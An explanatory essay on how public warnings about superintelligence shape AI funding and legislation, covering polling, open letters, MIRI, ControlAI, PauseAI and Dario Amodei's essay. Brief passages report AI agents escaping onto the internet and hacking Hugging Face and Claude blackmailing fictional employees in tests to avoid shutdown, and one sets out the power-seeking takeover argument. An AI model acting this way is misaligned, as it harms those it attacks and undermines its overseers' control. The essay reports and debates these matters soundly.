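# Public awareness and the politics of AI risk: how talk of superintelligence changes funding and policy

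## How talk about AI risk can reach budgets and laws

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Some AI researchers expect it within years and think it could kill everyone. Others expect it to cure diseases and make the world rich. Still others see the subject as a distraction from what AI already does, or as a sales pitch.

These people also disagree about how to speak of superintelligence in public. Such talk can lead to regulation and to funding for safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable. It can also attract investors to the companies building the technology, or expose the speaker to ridicule. Some campaigners want to warn the public as plainly as possible, while others prefer measured claims and limited rules. Critics dismiss the warnings as hype. Enthusiasts present superintelligence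 as a promise, and some observers think both the promise and the warnings sound religious.

### Superintelligence and extinction risk

The British statistician I. J. Good broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He defined this as a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Barrat, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

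Good added the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, says most writers leave this out when they quote the passage. In a 1998 biographical note, Good said he had come to suspect that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the paper's opening sentence, because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

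The usual definition today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any intellect that greatly outdoes humans in virtually every domain of interest, so a program that beats everyone only at chess does not qualify. Bostrom's 1997 wording named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, as TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala record on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The definition gives no test for deciding whether a particular system is superintelligent. Wilks (2019), who thinks Bostrom declared AI dangerous without examining its methods in any detail, notes that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague.

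Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. "Existential risk" is broader. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* used the term for an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world in which people survive but have permanently lost control to machines would count. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* adds that extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too early, since the physics of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway. Speakers often use the two terms interchangeably, so a listener who hears "existential" may not know whether the speaker means that people would die or that they would live under the control of machines.

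Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. By 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were publicly voicing concern, and an open letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, further letters called for a pause in training the most powerful models and for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. That September Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledged in its share prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The same month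 "Super Intelligence" became the US government's preferred name for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots, so the official term is now broader than Bostrom's.

### What polls measure

Both sides of the argument cite polls, and they often treat four different measurements as one.

| Measurement | What the pollster does | What a high figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted awareness | Asks an open question about dangers to humanity and counts the people who name AI | People already have AI in mind as a danger |
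| Concern | Names a risk and asks how worried the respondent is | People share the worry once somebody raises it |
| Salience | Asks which problems matter most | The issue can compete with prices, jobs and health |
| Support for a policy | Describes a rule and asks who is for it | People like the rule, at least before they hear what it costs |

People can be concerned about AI without considering it one of the most important problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public for AI regulation, report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own survey of the United States and four European countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

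Support can also shrink when a poll question mentions how a policy would be paid for. Garritzmann, Busemeyer and Neimanns report in *Under what conditions can public opinion affect policy-making?* that 72% of people surveyed in eight European countries favoured spending more on education. Support fell to 48% when the question said that higher taxes would pay for it, to 41% with higher public debt, and to 25% with cuts to other parts of the welfare state.

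Salience is the hardest of the four to interpret. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) argues that the answers mix up how much people care about an issue with how badly things are going. In the model, each voter gives each issue a weight, *b*, and the weights add up to 1. The size of the problem is the distance between what the voter wants, *S*, and what the government does or achieves, *Q*. The voter names the issue for which *b* × |*S* − *Q*| is largest.

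In an example with invented numbers, a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.2, and spreads the rest over issues that are going well. The economy is 2 points from where the voter wants it, and AI policy is 4 points away. Multiplying weight by distance gives 1.0 for the economy and 0.8 for AI, so the voter names the economy. If the economy then improves to 1 point away, its product drops to 0.5 and the voter names AI, although nothing about AI has changed.

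American polls from 1973 to 2000 fit the model. Wlezien found that more people named the economy when economic indicators worsened, and more named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia rose, which he used as a proxy for foreign threat. So AI could climb the rankings because other problems have eased, and a war or a recession could push it back down even if people care about it as much as before.

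Wide support for a rule can still leave a politician with little reason to back it. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 80% favour a rule requiring companies to test AI models before release, but only 2% call AI their top issue. Only those 2,000 voters might let the rule decide their vote. If they split like everyone else, 1,600 support the rule and 400 oppose it. If a quarter of each group would switch candidates over it, a legislator who backs the rule gains 400 votes and loses 100. But if an industry group that dislikes the rule then pays for advertisements on another subject, and these lose the legislator 300 votes, the legislator ends up with no net gain from backing the rule.

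If the share of voters who put AI first rises to 20% and everything else stays the same, including the district's opinions of the rule, backing the rule brings a net 3,000 votes before the advertisements and 2,700 after them. There is then what Trippenbach and colleagues call "policy demand", meaning public pressure strong enough that politicians expect to gain by acting or lose by not acting.

### The mass route and the elite route

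Talk can influence laws through voters. In this mass route, a film, a book or a run of news stories makes people aware of a danger, enough of them come to care about it, and elected officials respond. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary on climate change, as films that drew more attention to their subjects.

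There is also evidence linking public concern to legislators' attention. *Who Leads?*, a study that uses social media to compare what legislators and the public pay attention to, summarises earlier research on the US Congress. On the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade, the share of congressional hearings devoted to an issue moved closely with the share of the public who named it as the most important problem. This correlation doesn't show who was following whom. It also concerns only attention, and Congress can hold many hearings on an issue without passing a law.

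A book or a letter can instead reach one reader who controls money or holds office. A donor then funds a research institute, a founder starts a company, or an official adds an item to a budget. This elite route can be quick because it doesn't need a majority or an election. But it depends heavily on what a few people happen to conclude, and voters have little say in it.

Which route is open depends on the subject. *The democratic deficit on salient issues* (Hare and Monogan, 2018) distinguishes "easy" issues, on which people can form an opinion without much background knowledge, from "hard" ones. Earlier research on state health insurance mandates, a hard issue, found that policy followed the preferences of elites more than those of the public. Technical standards for testing the most powerful AI models also look like a hard issue, while the question of whether children should have chatbot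 companions looks much easier.

The routes also overlap, since donors and opponents of regulation can both pay for campaigns aimed at voters. Trippenbach and colleagues mention several new Super PACs (American groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) whose backers hope to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. The cryptocurrency industry had already used this method successfully.

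A reader who accepts that superintelligence is possible may decide to build it, so the same description of an enormously powerful machine can lead an investor and a safety researcher to fund opposite things. Good's 1965 paper invited readers to build it, since it opens with the claim that humanity needs the machine soon. The paper also made something like a business case. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that building a machine as clever as a person was pointless because there are cheaper ways of making people. Good replied, in a passage Barrat quotes, that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

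### When opinion moves policy

Political scientists broadly agree that public opinion influences policy in democracies, especially when an issue is salient. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated opinion in the American states on 39 policies, from abortion to law enforcement. States were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents favoured it, but the law matched what the majority wanted only half the time. Even majority support can therefore fall well short of securing a law.

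Hare and Monogan report that in 2014 majorities in all 50 states favoured requiring employers to use E-Verify, a system that confirms workers' immigration status, but only 19 states had some such requirement. They also looked again at seven questions about immigration and health, subjects that had risen in the news since 2008, and found that the gap between opinion and law had narrowed somewhat. States were more likely to bring their law into line with opinion when the majority was large. The study compared only two points in time, so it cannot show that the subjects' greater prominence caused the change.

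Garritzmann and colleagues argue that public opinion counts only when an issue is highly salient and people want roughly the same thing. Under these conditions, which they call "loud politics", politicians receive a clear signal and have electoral reasons to follow it. When an issue is salient but the public is split, which they call "loud but noisy politics", opinion can force the issue onto the agenda, but the governing parties decide what to do about it. That could easily happen with AI. One voter may worry about extinction, another about their job and another about a chatbot their child uses, and the government could respond with a law that satisfies none of them.

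Attention to an issue may not give the public more power over policy. Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, was concerned that researchers see only the issues pollsters choose to ask about. Across hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, the study found that public opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes. On highly salient issues that attracted media attention, the relationship was negative.

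Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by state legislators, on 33 laws in 10 states, with the results of later referendums on the same laws. This is a cleaner test than a poll because citizens voted on the same laws as the legislators. Legislators sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district majority's view, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Media attention, close elections and approaching term limits made no reliable difference.

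Matsusaka's result is weaker evidence against the salience finding than it first appears, because every law in the sample had angered enough people to force a referendum. The study therefore mostly compares contested laws, and is less informative about what happens when an obscure subject becomes prominent. The result does weaken the idea that legislators follow the news, fear voters and change their positions in response. If legislators mostly vote according to their existing beliefs, talk about AI may have more effect by changing those beliefs, or who gets elected, than by rousing constituents between elections. Either way, high public support for an AI rule is a poor basis for predicting a law when the issue has low salience.

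### Where the positions part

Much of the quarrel over how to speak about superintelligence comes down to five questions that evidence can at least partly settle.

- Does talk change what people believe? Those who favour plain warnings think the public will take a frightening claim seriously if it hears one stated directly. Others expect people to shut it out, or to stop trusting whoever made it.
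- Does belief become pressure? A person can agree with a pollster that AI might end humanity and then vote on the price of food.
- Where does the money go? Alarm may pay for safety research. It may also convince investors that AI companies are about to own the most valuable machine in history.
- Does law follow, and whose law? Supporters of warnings hope for binding limits on the most powerful systems. Some critics expect regulatory capture instead, meaning rules that the large companies shape to suit themselves, for example by shutting out competitors.
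- Does religious language do harm? Talk of salvation, doom and a day of reckoning may make listeners care about a remote subject, or it may give them a reason to dismiss the technical argument along with the sermon.

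## The case for warning the public plainly

People who favour plain warnings argue that a politician who wants to halt the most powerful AI projects needs voters who want that too, because a halt would cost companies money and might end a country's lead over its rivals. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its campaigners but said she could not act without public support. The movement wants to build a bloc of voters who care about existential risk, because it thinks politicians lack one and more policy proposals won't be enough.

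Others argue that the public should be warned because its consent matters. If a product might kill everyone, everyone has a stake in whether a company builds it, and people can't object to a danger that experts discuss only among themselves. This argument doesn't depend on warnings changing the law. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

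The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, adds that softened claims mislead. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI complains that many people at more diplomatic organisations share its fears in private but give the public a "watered-down version". A listener who hears only a request for safety reports will reasonably conclude that safety reports can deal with the danger. MIRI also worries that legislators will weaken a mild request further when they bargain over it. It expects strong laws only if politicians believe that AI smarter than people, with goals its makers did not intend, would kill everyone, including the politicians' own children.

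This last argument supports candour, but not necessarily MIRI's message. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would also mislead the public by sounding as certain as MIRI does. If all the experts spoke plainly, the public would hear them disagree.

### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter on AI safety in 2015, alongside a round of research grants. Its 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was far more demanding. Published on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The pause had to be public, cover every key developer and be open to outside verification. If the laboratories would not agree to it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

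The signatories also said how to use the time. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. OpenAI had itself written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit growth in the computing power they used, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

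The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, stressed that the organisers were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

The institute counts 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed, as did Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Among the signatories, Musk was worried about existential risk, while the psychologist Gary Marcus was more concerned about AI-generated propaganda. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

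No laboratory paused. Musk had predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. A year after the letter, the institute observed that companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure for training even larger models.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this statement too. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that the March letter had asked to stop.

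They risked little by signing, because the sentence describes a danger without committing anyone to a remedy. The center's aim was also modest. It said people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks of AI, and it hoped to make this easier. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". The White House press secretary said the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities.

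### What a letter can do when its demand fails

People can still learn from a letter what others think. A researcher who fears extinction may keep quiet because colleagues might find the idea absurd, and those colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names shows each of them that others agree, and that everyone else can see this too. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge. The stated purpose of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the successor to the 2023 letters, is to create it.

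There is some evidence that plain warnings worked in 2023. MIRI wrote in a strategy update that machine-learning researchers and others had begun to take extinction more seriously, and that the one-sentence statement and public statements by Hinton and Bengio seemed pivotal. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI that year by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI's staff wrote that in January they would not have predicted this level of interest. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies were prepared to sign a request for the US government's help in building the tools for a slowdown.

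But MIRI's own list of what changed in 2023 starts with how impressive OpenAI's new models were. Millions of people were trying ChatGPT when the letters appeared, so nobody can say how much of the new interest came from the letters and how much from the product.

When the demand failed, the companies also learned that they could ignore more than 30,000 signatures without suffering for it. Meeting the demand would have required each company to act against its own interest, since one that stopped alone would fall behind. A government can bind all the companies in its territory at once, so campaigners have a reason to focus on legislators instead.

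### Why MIRI gave up on research as its main plan

MIRI has changed its mind before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided this was quite wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on how to make such AI safe. In 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme it had started three years earlier had "largely failed".

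The public's reaction in 2023 gave MIRI another option. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and people outside the field responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected. MIRI now ranks policy and communication above research. It wants the major powers to halt the worldwide development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. As a fallback it asks for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop development if governments later decide they must. MIRI thinks even this plan is very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other it knows of.

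One MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that presenting technical evidence to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public. She did not expect much regulation within one to three years.

A reader of the update objected that MIRI was giving up too early. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, until Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to making superintelligence safe, so their failure is weak evidence that it can't be done. If a solution might arrive in time, a worldwide halt is also much harder to justify.

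MIRI plans to introduce newcomers to the subject through interviews and social media posts, then give them the full argument in longer-lasting material such as a website or a book. MIRI leaves protests to other groups. It also leaves it to them to demonstrate alarming AI abilities, because it believes that by the time anyone can demonstrate the worst ones, it will be too late.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI systems by training rather than designing them piece by piece, which can leave the systems with drives that nobody chose and nobody can reliably detect. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would have no reason to keep people alive and would be able to defeat them. They therefore want an international treaty to stop work toward superintelligence, with monitoring of anyone who owns more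 than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, but the treaty does not exist. Sales figures also can't show how many readers the book persuaded and how many already agreed. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has tried to measure such changes of mind with surveys.

### A broader coalition for a prohibition

Five weeks after the book, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the range of signatories, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

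Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed too, along with five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. It reported more than 50,000 signatures shortly after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015.

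Support was this broad partly because people could read the text in different ways. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt attacked companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. A legislator can't tell from the names how many of these people would support a treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want.

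The institute released a poll of Americans along with the statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes the 31% who chose neither answer, some of whom may have had no opinion. The 64% was strong enough to use on its own, and a campaign that rests on telling people the truth ought to have used it.

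The institute has kept widening its coalition. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. In March it organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, limiting concentrated power and protecting human experience. The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders both endorsed it, and by September more than a million people had signed. This is close to the coalition-building that MIRI has renounced. It attracts far more people, but many of them may have joined out of concern for their children or their jobs and have no view on extinction.

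Politicians have since proposed bans of their own. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The ban would cover any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That is a much lower threshold than the statement's, which concerns machines that outperform everyone.

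### ControlAI and the legislators

Staff at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, write to members of parliament who have never heard of them, ask for a meeting and explain the risk of extinction "without mincing words" (ControlAI, 2026). They then invite the member to sign a public statement. By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

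ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the British campaign first set out to make lawmakers aware of the problem, and that conversations moved on to a prohibition as lawmakers came to understand it. A lawmaker's signature therefore shows that they take the threat seriously, but it may not show that they support a ban.

An outside evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 British signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three sat in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost evenly between the two houses, so roughly 46 were members of the House of Commons, about 7% of its 650 seats. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's push to have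 AI recognised as a security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

These numbers are evidence against the fear that legislators will laugh at talk of extinction, though members who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email asking for one. They also suggest that meeting lawmakers in person won most of the signatures. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and its British subscribers sent lawmakers over 10,000 emails. The same evaluation attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to those emails, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. So far ControlAI has relied mainly on the elite route, although emails from constituents are a growing part of its campaign.

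In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted with a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the steps that lead to it and have the government begin negotiating an international agreement. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues for that order on the grounds that no state gains from a technology that would take away every state's sovereignty, so governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because parliament gives them so little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that members often introduce such bills to draw attention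 to an issue.

### PauseAI and the streets

PauseAI is trying to build the voter support that the member of the European Parliament lacked. It has groups in more than 15 countries and says it has spent only about $600,000 since 2023. In Britain it has also lobbied politicians directly. Miller (2026), in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, reports an open letter signed by 63 British politicians and a conference in the European Parliament.

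The protests first targeted the companies. On 28 February 2026 marchers in London went from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people protested there the following month. They asked each company for a conditional promise to pause if all the other leading laboratories did. This fixes a weakness of the 2023 letter, because a company that makes the promise loses nothing while its rivals carry on and can no longer use them as an excuse.

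The first British protest, in 2023, was two people outside Google DeepMind's office. One was Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. As late as mid-2025, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). They had been reading about AI agents that hacked companies and about a warning of a 10% chance of extinction.

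On 21 November PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far, to demand a formal moratorium. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at around 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds. Even if the "tens of thousands" who had signed up were only 20,000, the number who marched was at most one-twentieth of that.

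This surge partly supports the case for plain warnings. In three years, campaigners had never brought more than a few hundred people onto the streets. That changed when AI systems did something alarming while an insider was saying how bad things could get. PauseAI UK had written earlier in the year that progress in AI would drive its growth more than any effort at persuasion, and that it benefited from being the established group for worried people to join. On this view, the early warnings mattered because they built an organisation that was ready when the news arrived.

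But worried people don't all join the same group. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion, an environmental movement, and a group called Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people to Downing Street. They carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us" and complained about data centres' energy use. To a minister, this begins to look like what Garritzmann and colleagues call loud but noisy politics, in which the public wants action but disagrees about which action to take.

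### Whether repeated alarms cost credibility

In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a warning against training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have since released many such models, and humanity has survived. Someone who remembers only this may ignore the next warning, even though the signatories never predicted that the first model after GPT-4 would be fatal.

A reader of MIRI's update raised a narrower version of this worry. If MIRI stakes its reputation on the claim that making superintelligence safe is extremely hard, and researchers then appear to make progress, MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other arguments. This could happen even if the progress were an illusion, as long as outsiders couldn't recognise it as one.

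Another reader answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turns out to be wrong, people should trust it less and groups with better judgment more. A reply on MIRI's behalf added that MIRI's case does not rest on this claim alone. MIRI accepts that blunt speech may get it "discounted or uninvited in the short term". It hopes to gain a reputation for honesty, which would be more useful in a crisis than a record of careful diplomacy.

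It also helps the campaigners that a decade without catastrophe would be almost no evidence against a 10% warning. Suppose a listener has equal confidence in two experts, one who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and one who puts it at 1%. If ten years pass and nothing happens, the first expert will have given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the listener's confidence in the first should fall from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. Sceptics can fairly complain that this also makes such a warning very hard to prove wrong.

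Most people do not apply Bayes' rule to what they read, and news reports do not always preserve the numbers in a warning. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had warned of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot's article the following day attributed PauseAI's surge to warnings of a 10% chance by the end of the decade, which was about four years away instead of ten. If both articles refer to the same warning, Foot's readers may decide in 2031 that it was a false alarm, when more than half of the original ten years remain.

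## The case for measured claims and limited rules

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that alarming claims can do more than damage credibility, and that sensational warnings made AI risk a partisan subject. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds the technology he warns about. In his view, people who want lasting rules should speak soberly and keep their requests limited until they have evidence for bigger ones.

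Amodei does take the danger seriously. His essay is about "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A company could run millions of copies of such a system, which Amodei compares to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away, and that a competent security official might call it the most serious threat to national security in a century.

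### How warnings could backfire

Amodei thinks that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. Their language put listeners off because it sounded like religion or science fiction, and they called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He writes that a backlash and cultural polarisation were inevitable, and that polarisation leads to gridlock. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although he believed real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

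A legislator might first hear about AI risk from someone who says that everyone will certainly die unless all AI work stops. If that person also seems to belong to a rival political camp, the legislator may dismiss the claim to show loyalty to their own side. Someone who later asks the same legislator for a modest rule, such as published safety tests, would then have to overcome a bad first impression.

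### Three rules for talking about risk

Amodei's first rule is to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He considers prophecies of salvation just as unhelpful.

The second rule is to acknowledge uncertainty. AI may advance more slowly than he expects, the risks he describes may never materialise, and he may have missed others. He adds that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find evidence that there is no danger.

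Amodei's third rule is to "intervene as surgically as possible". A company that chooses to do extra safety work pays for precautions it believes in, but a law also imposes costs on companies that think the danger is imaginary. Amodei allows that they may be right. Laws can also backfire, especially when the technology is changing quickly. If legislators require a test that wastes engineers' time and makes nobody safer, safety laws in general will look silly.

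Amodei therefore wanted to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make the leading companies disclose their safety practices. Anthropic supported both and helped craft them, partly so that they would exempt smaller companies. If the disclosures revealed a specific danger, legislators could write a law aimed at it. Amodei thought there was a decent chance that "much more significant action" would eventually be justified, but only on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

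### Whether "doomerism" describes a tone or an opinion

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls "doomerism" a slur. He thinks Amodei is telling readers to take the possibility of everyone's death seriously, but not too seriously, and not to speak of it too plainly. He endorses a longer reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) at around 40%. Greenblatt accepts that some people who think the risk is very high are unreasonable and sensationalist. That doesn't make a high estimate unreasonable, and people can be sensationalist about low risk too.

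The people Amodei calls doomers have some grounds for complaint, because he attributes a specific technical argument to many of them. According to this argument, developers train AI on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. A system could therefore learn to seek power in general, and eventually take it from humanity. Amodei objects that this is a vague argument about incentives, which its supporters mistake for proof. He also thinks it assumes an AI with a single narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

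Mowshowitz answers that the argument doesn't assume a single goal, since power is useful for almost any goal or mixture of goals. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says a superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. Mowshowitz also expects the humanlike quirks of current models to fade as AI becomes more capable. Both he and Greenblatt complain that Amodei considers only modest gains in ability and ignores that a country of geniuses would next build something much smarter than itself.

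This is a disagreement about how AI systems will behave, and people can be wrong about that without being religious. Amodei accepts a weaker version of the pessimists' conclusion. He thinks AI could turn destructive in ways nobody foresees, and cites laboratory tests in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. "Doomerism" would be a fairer term if he used it only for people who claim certainty or believe nothing can be done. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares only in part, since they propose a treaty to prevent the outcome they predict.

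Amodei also breaks his own rule about language when he opens with a scene from the science-fiction film *Contact*, as Mowshowitz points out, and says he wants to "jolt people awake". Even when a writer includes careful caveats, headline writers may leave them out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as "Anthropic's warning to the world" and picked out its bleakest passage. Some readers did engage with the detail, including Frazier (2026), who called the essay thorough in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* and evaluated its policy recommendations for legislators.

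### What caused the backlash

Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, whose own language he considers far more sensational. He also thinks humanity's survival so far made the warnings look overblown. He concedes campaigners made mistakes. He opposed the 2023 pause letter at the time and thought some proposed laws would have covered models that were too small.

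Sober requests should have met much less resistance than sensational ones if tone was the main cause. If the main cause was money, resistance should depend on how much a request would cost the industry, however polite the request is.

Amodei provides some of the best evidence for Mowshowitz's account. Anthropic had argued for chip export controls and "judicious" regulation in the sober manner Amodei recommends, and he reports that American policymakers largely rejected both. He blames the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn, which make even the simplest measures hard to pass. He also notes that the public seems very concerned about AI risk compared with policymakers. If sensational voices put policymakers off, it is odd that the public heard the same voices and stayed worried.

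Anthropic's legislative record is better evidence for limited requests than for measured language. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed, and Illinois followed with a similar law in 2026, while Yudkowsky and Soares have not won the treaty they want. But these transparency laws also required far less of the companies than a treaty would, so their passage is weak evidence about the effect of tone. Testing that effect would require putting the same request to similar legislators in different words.

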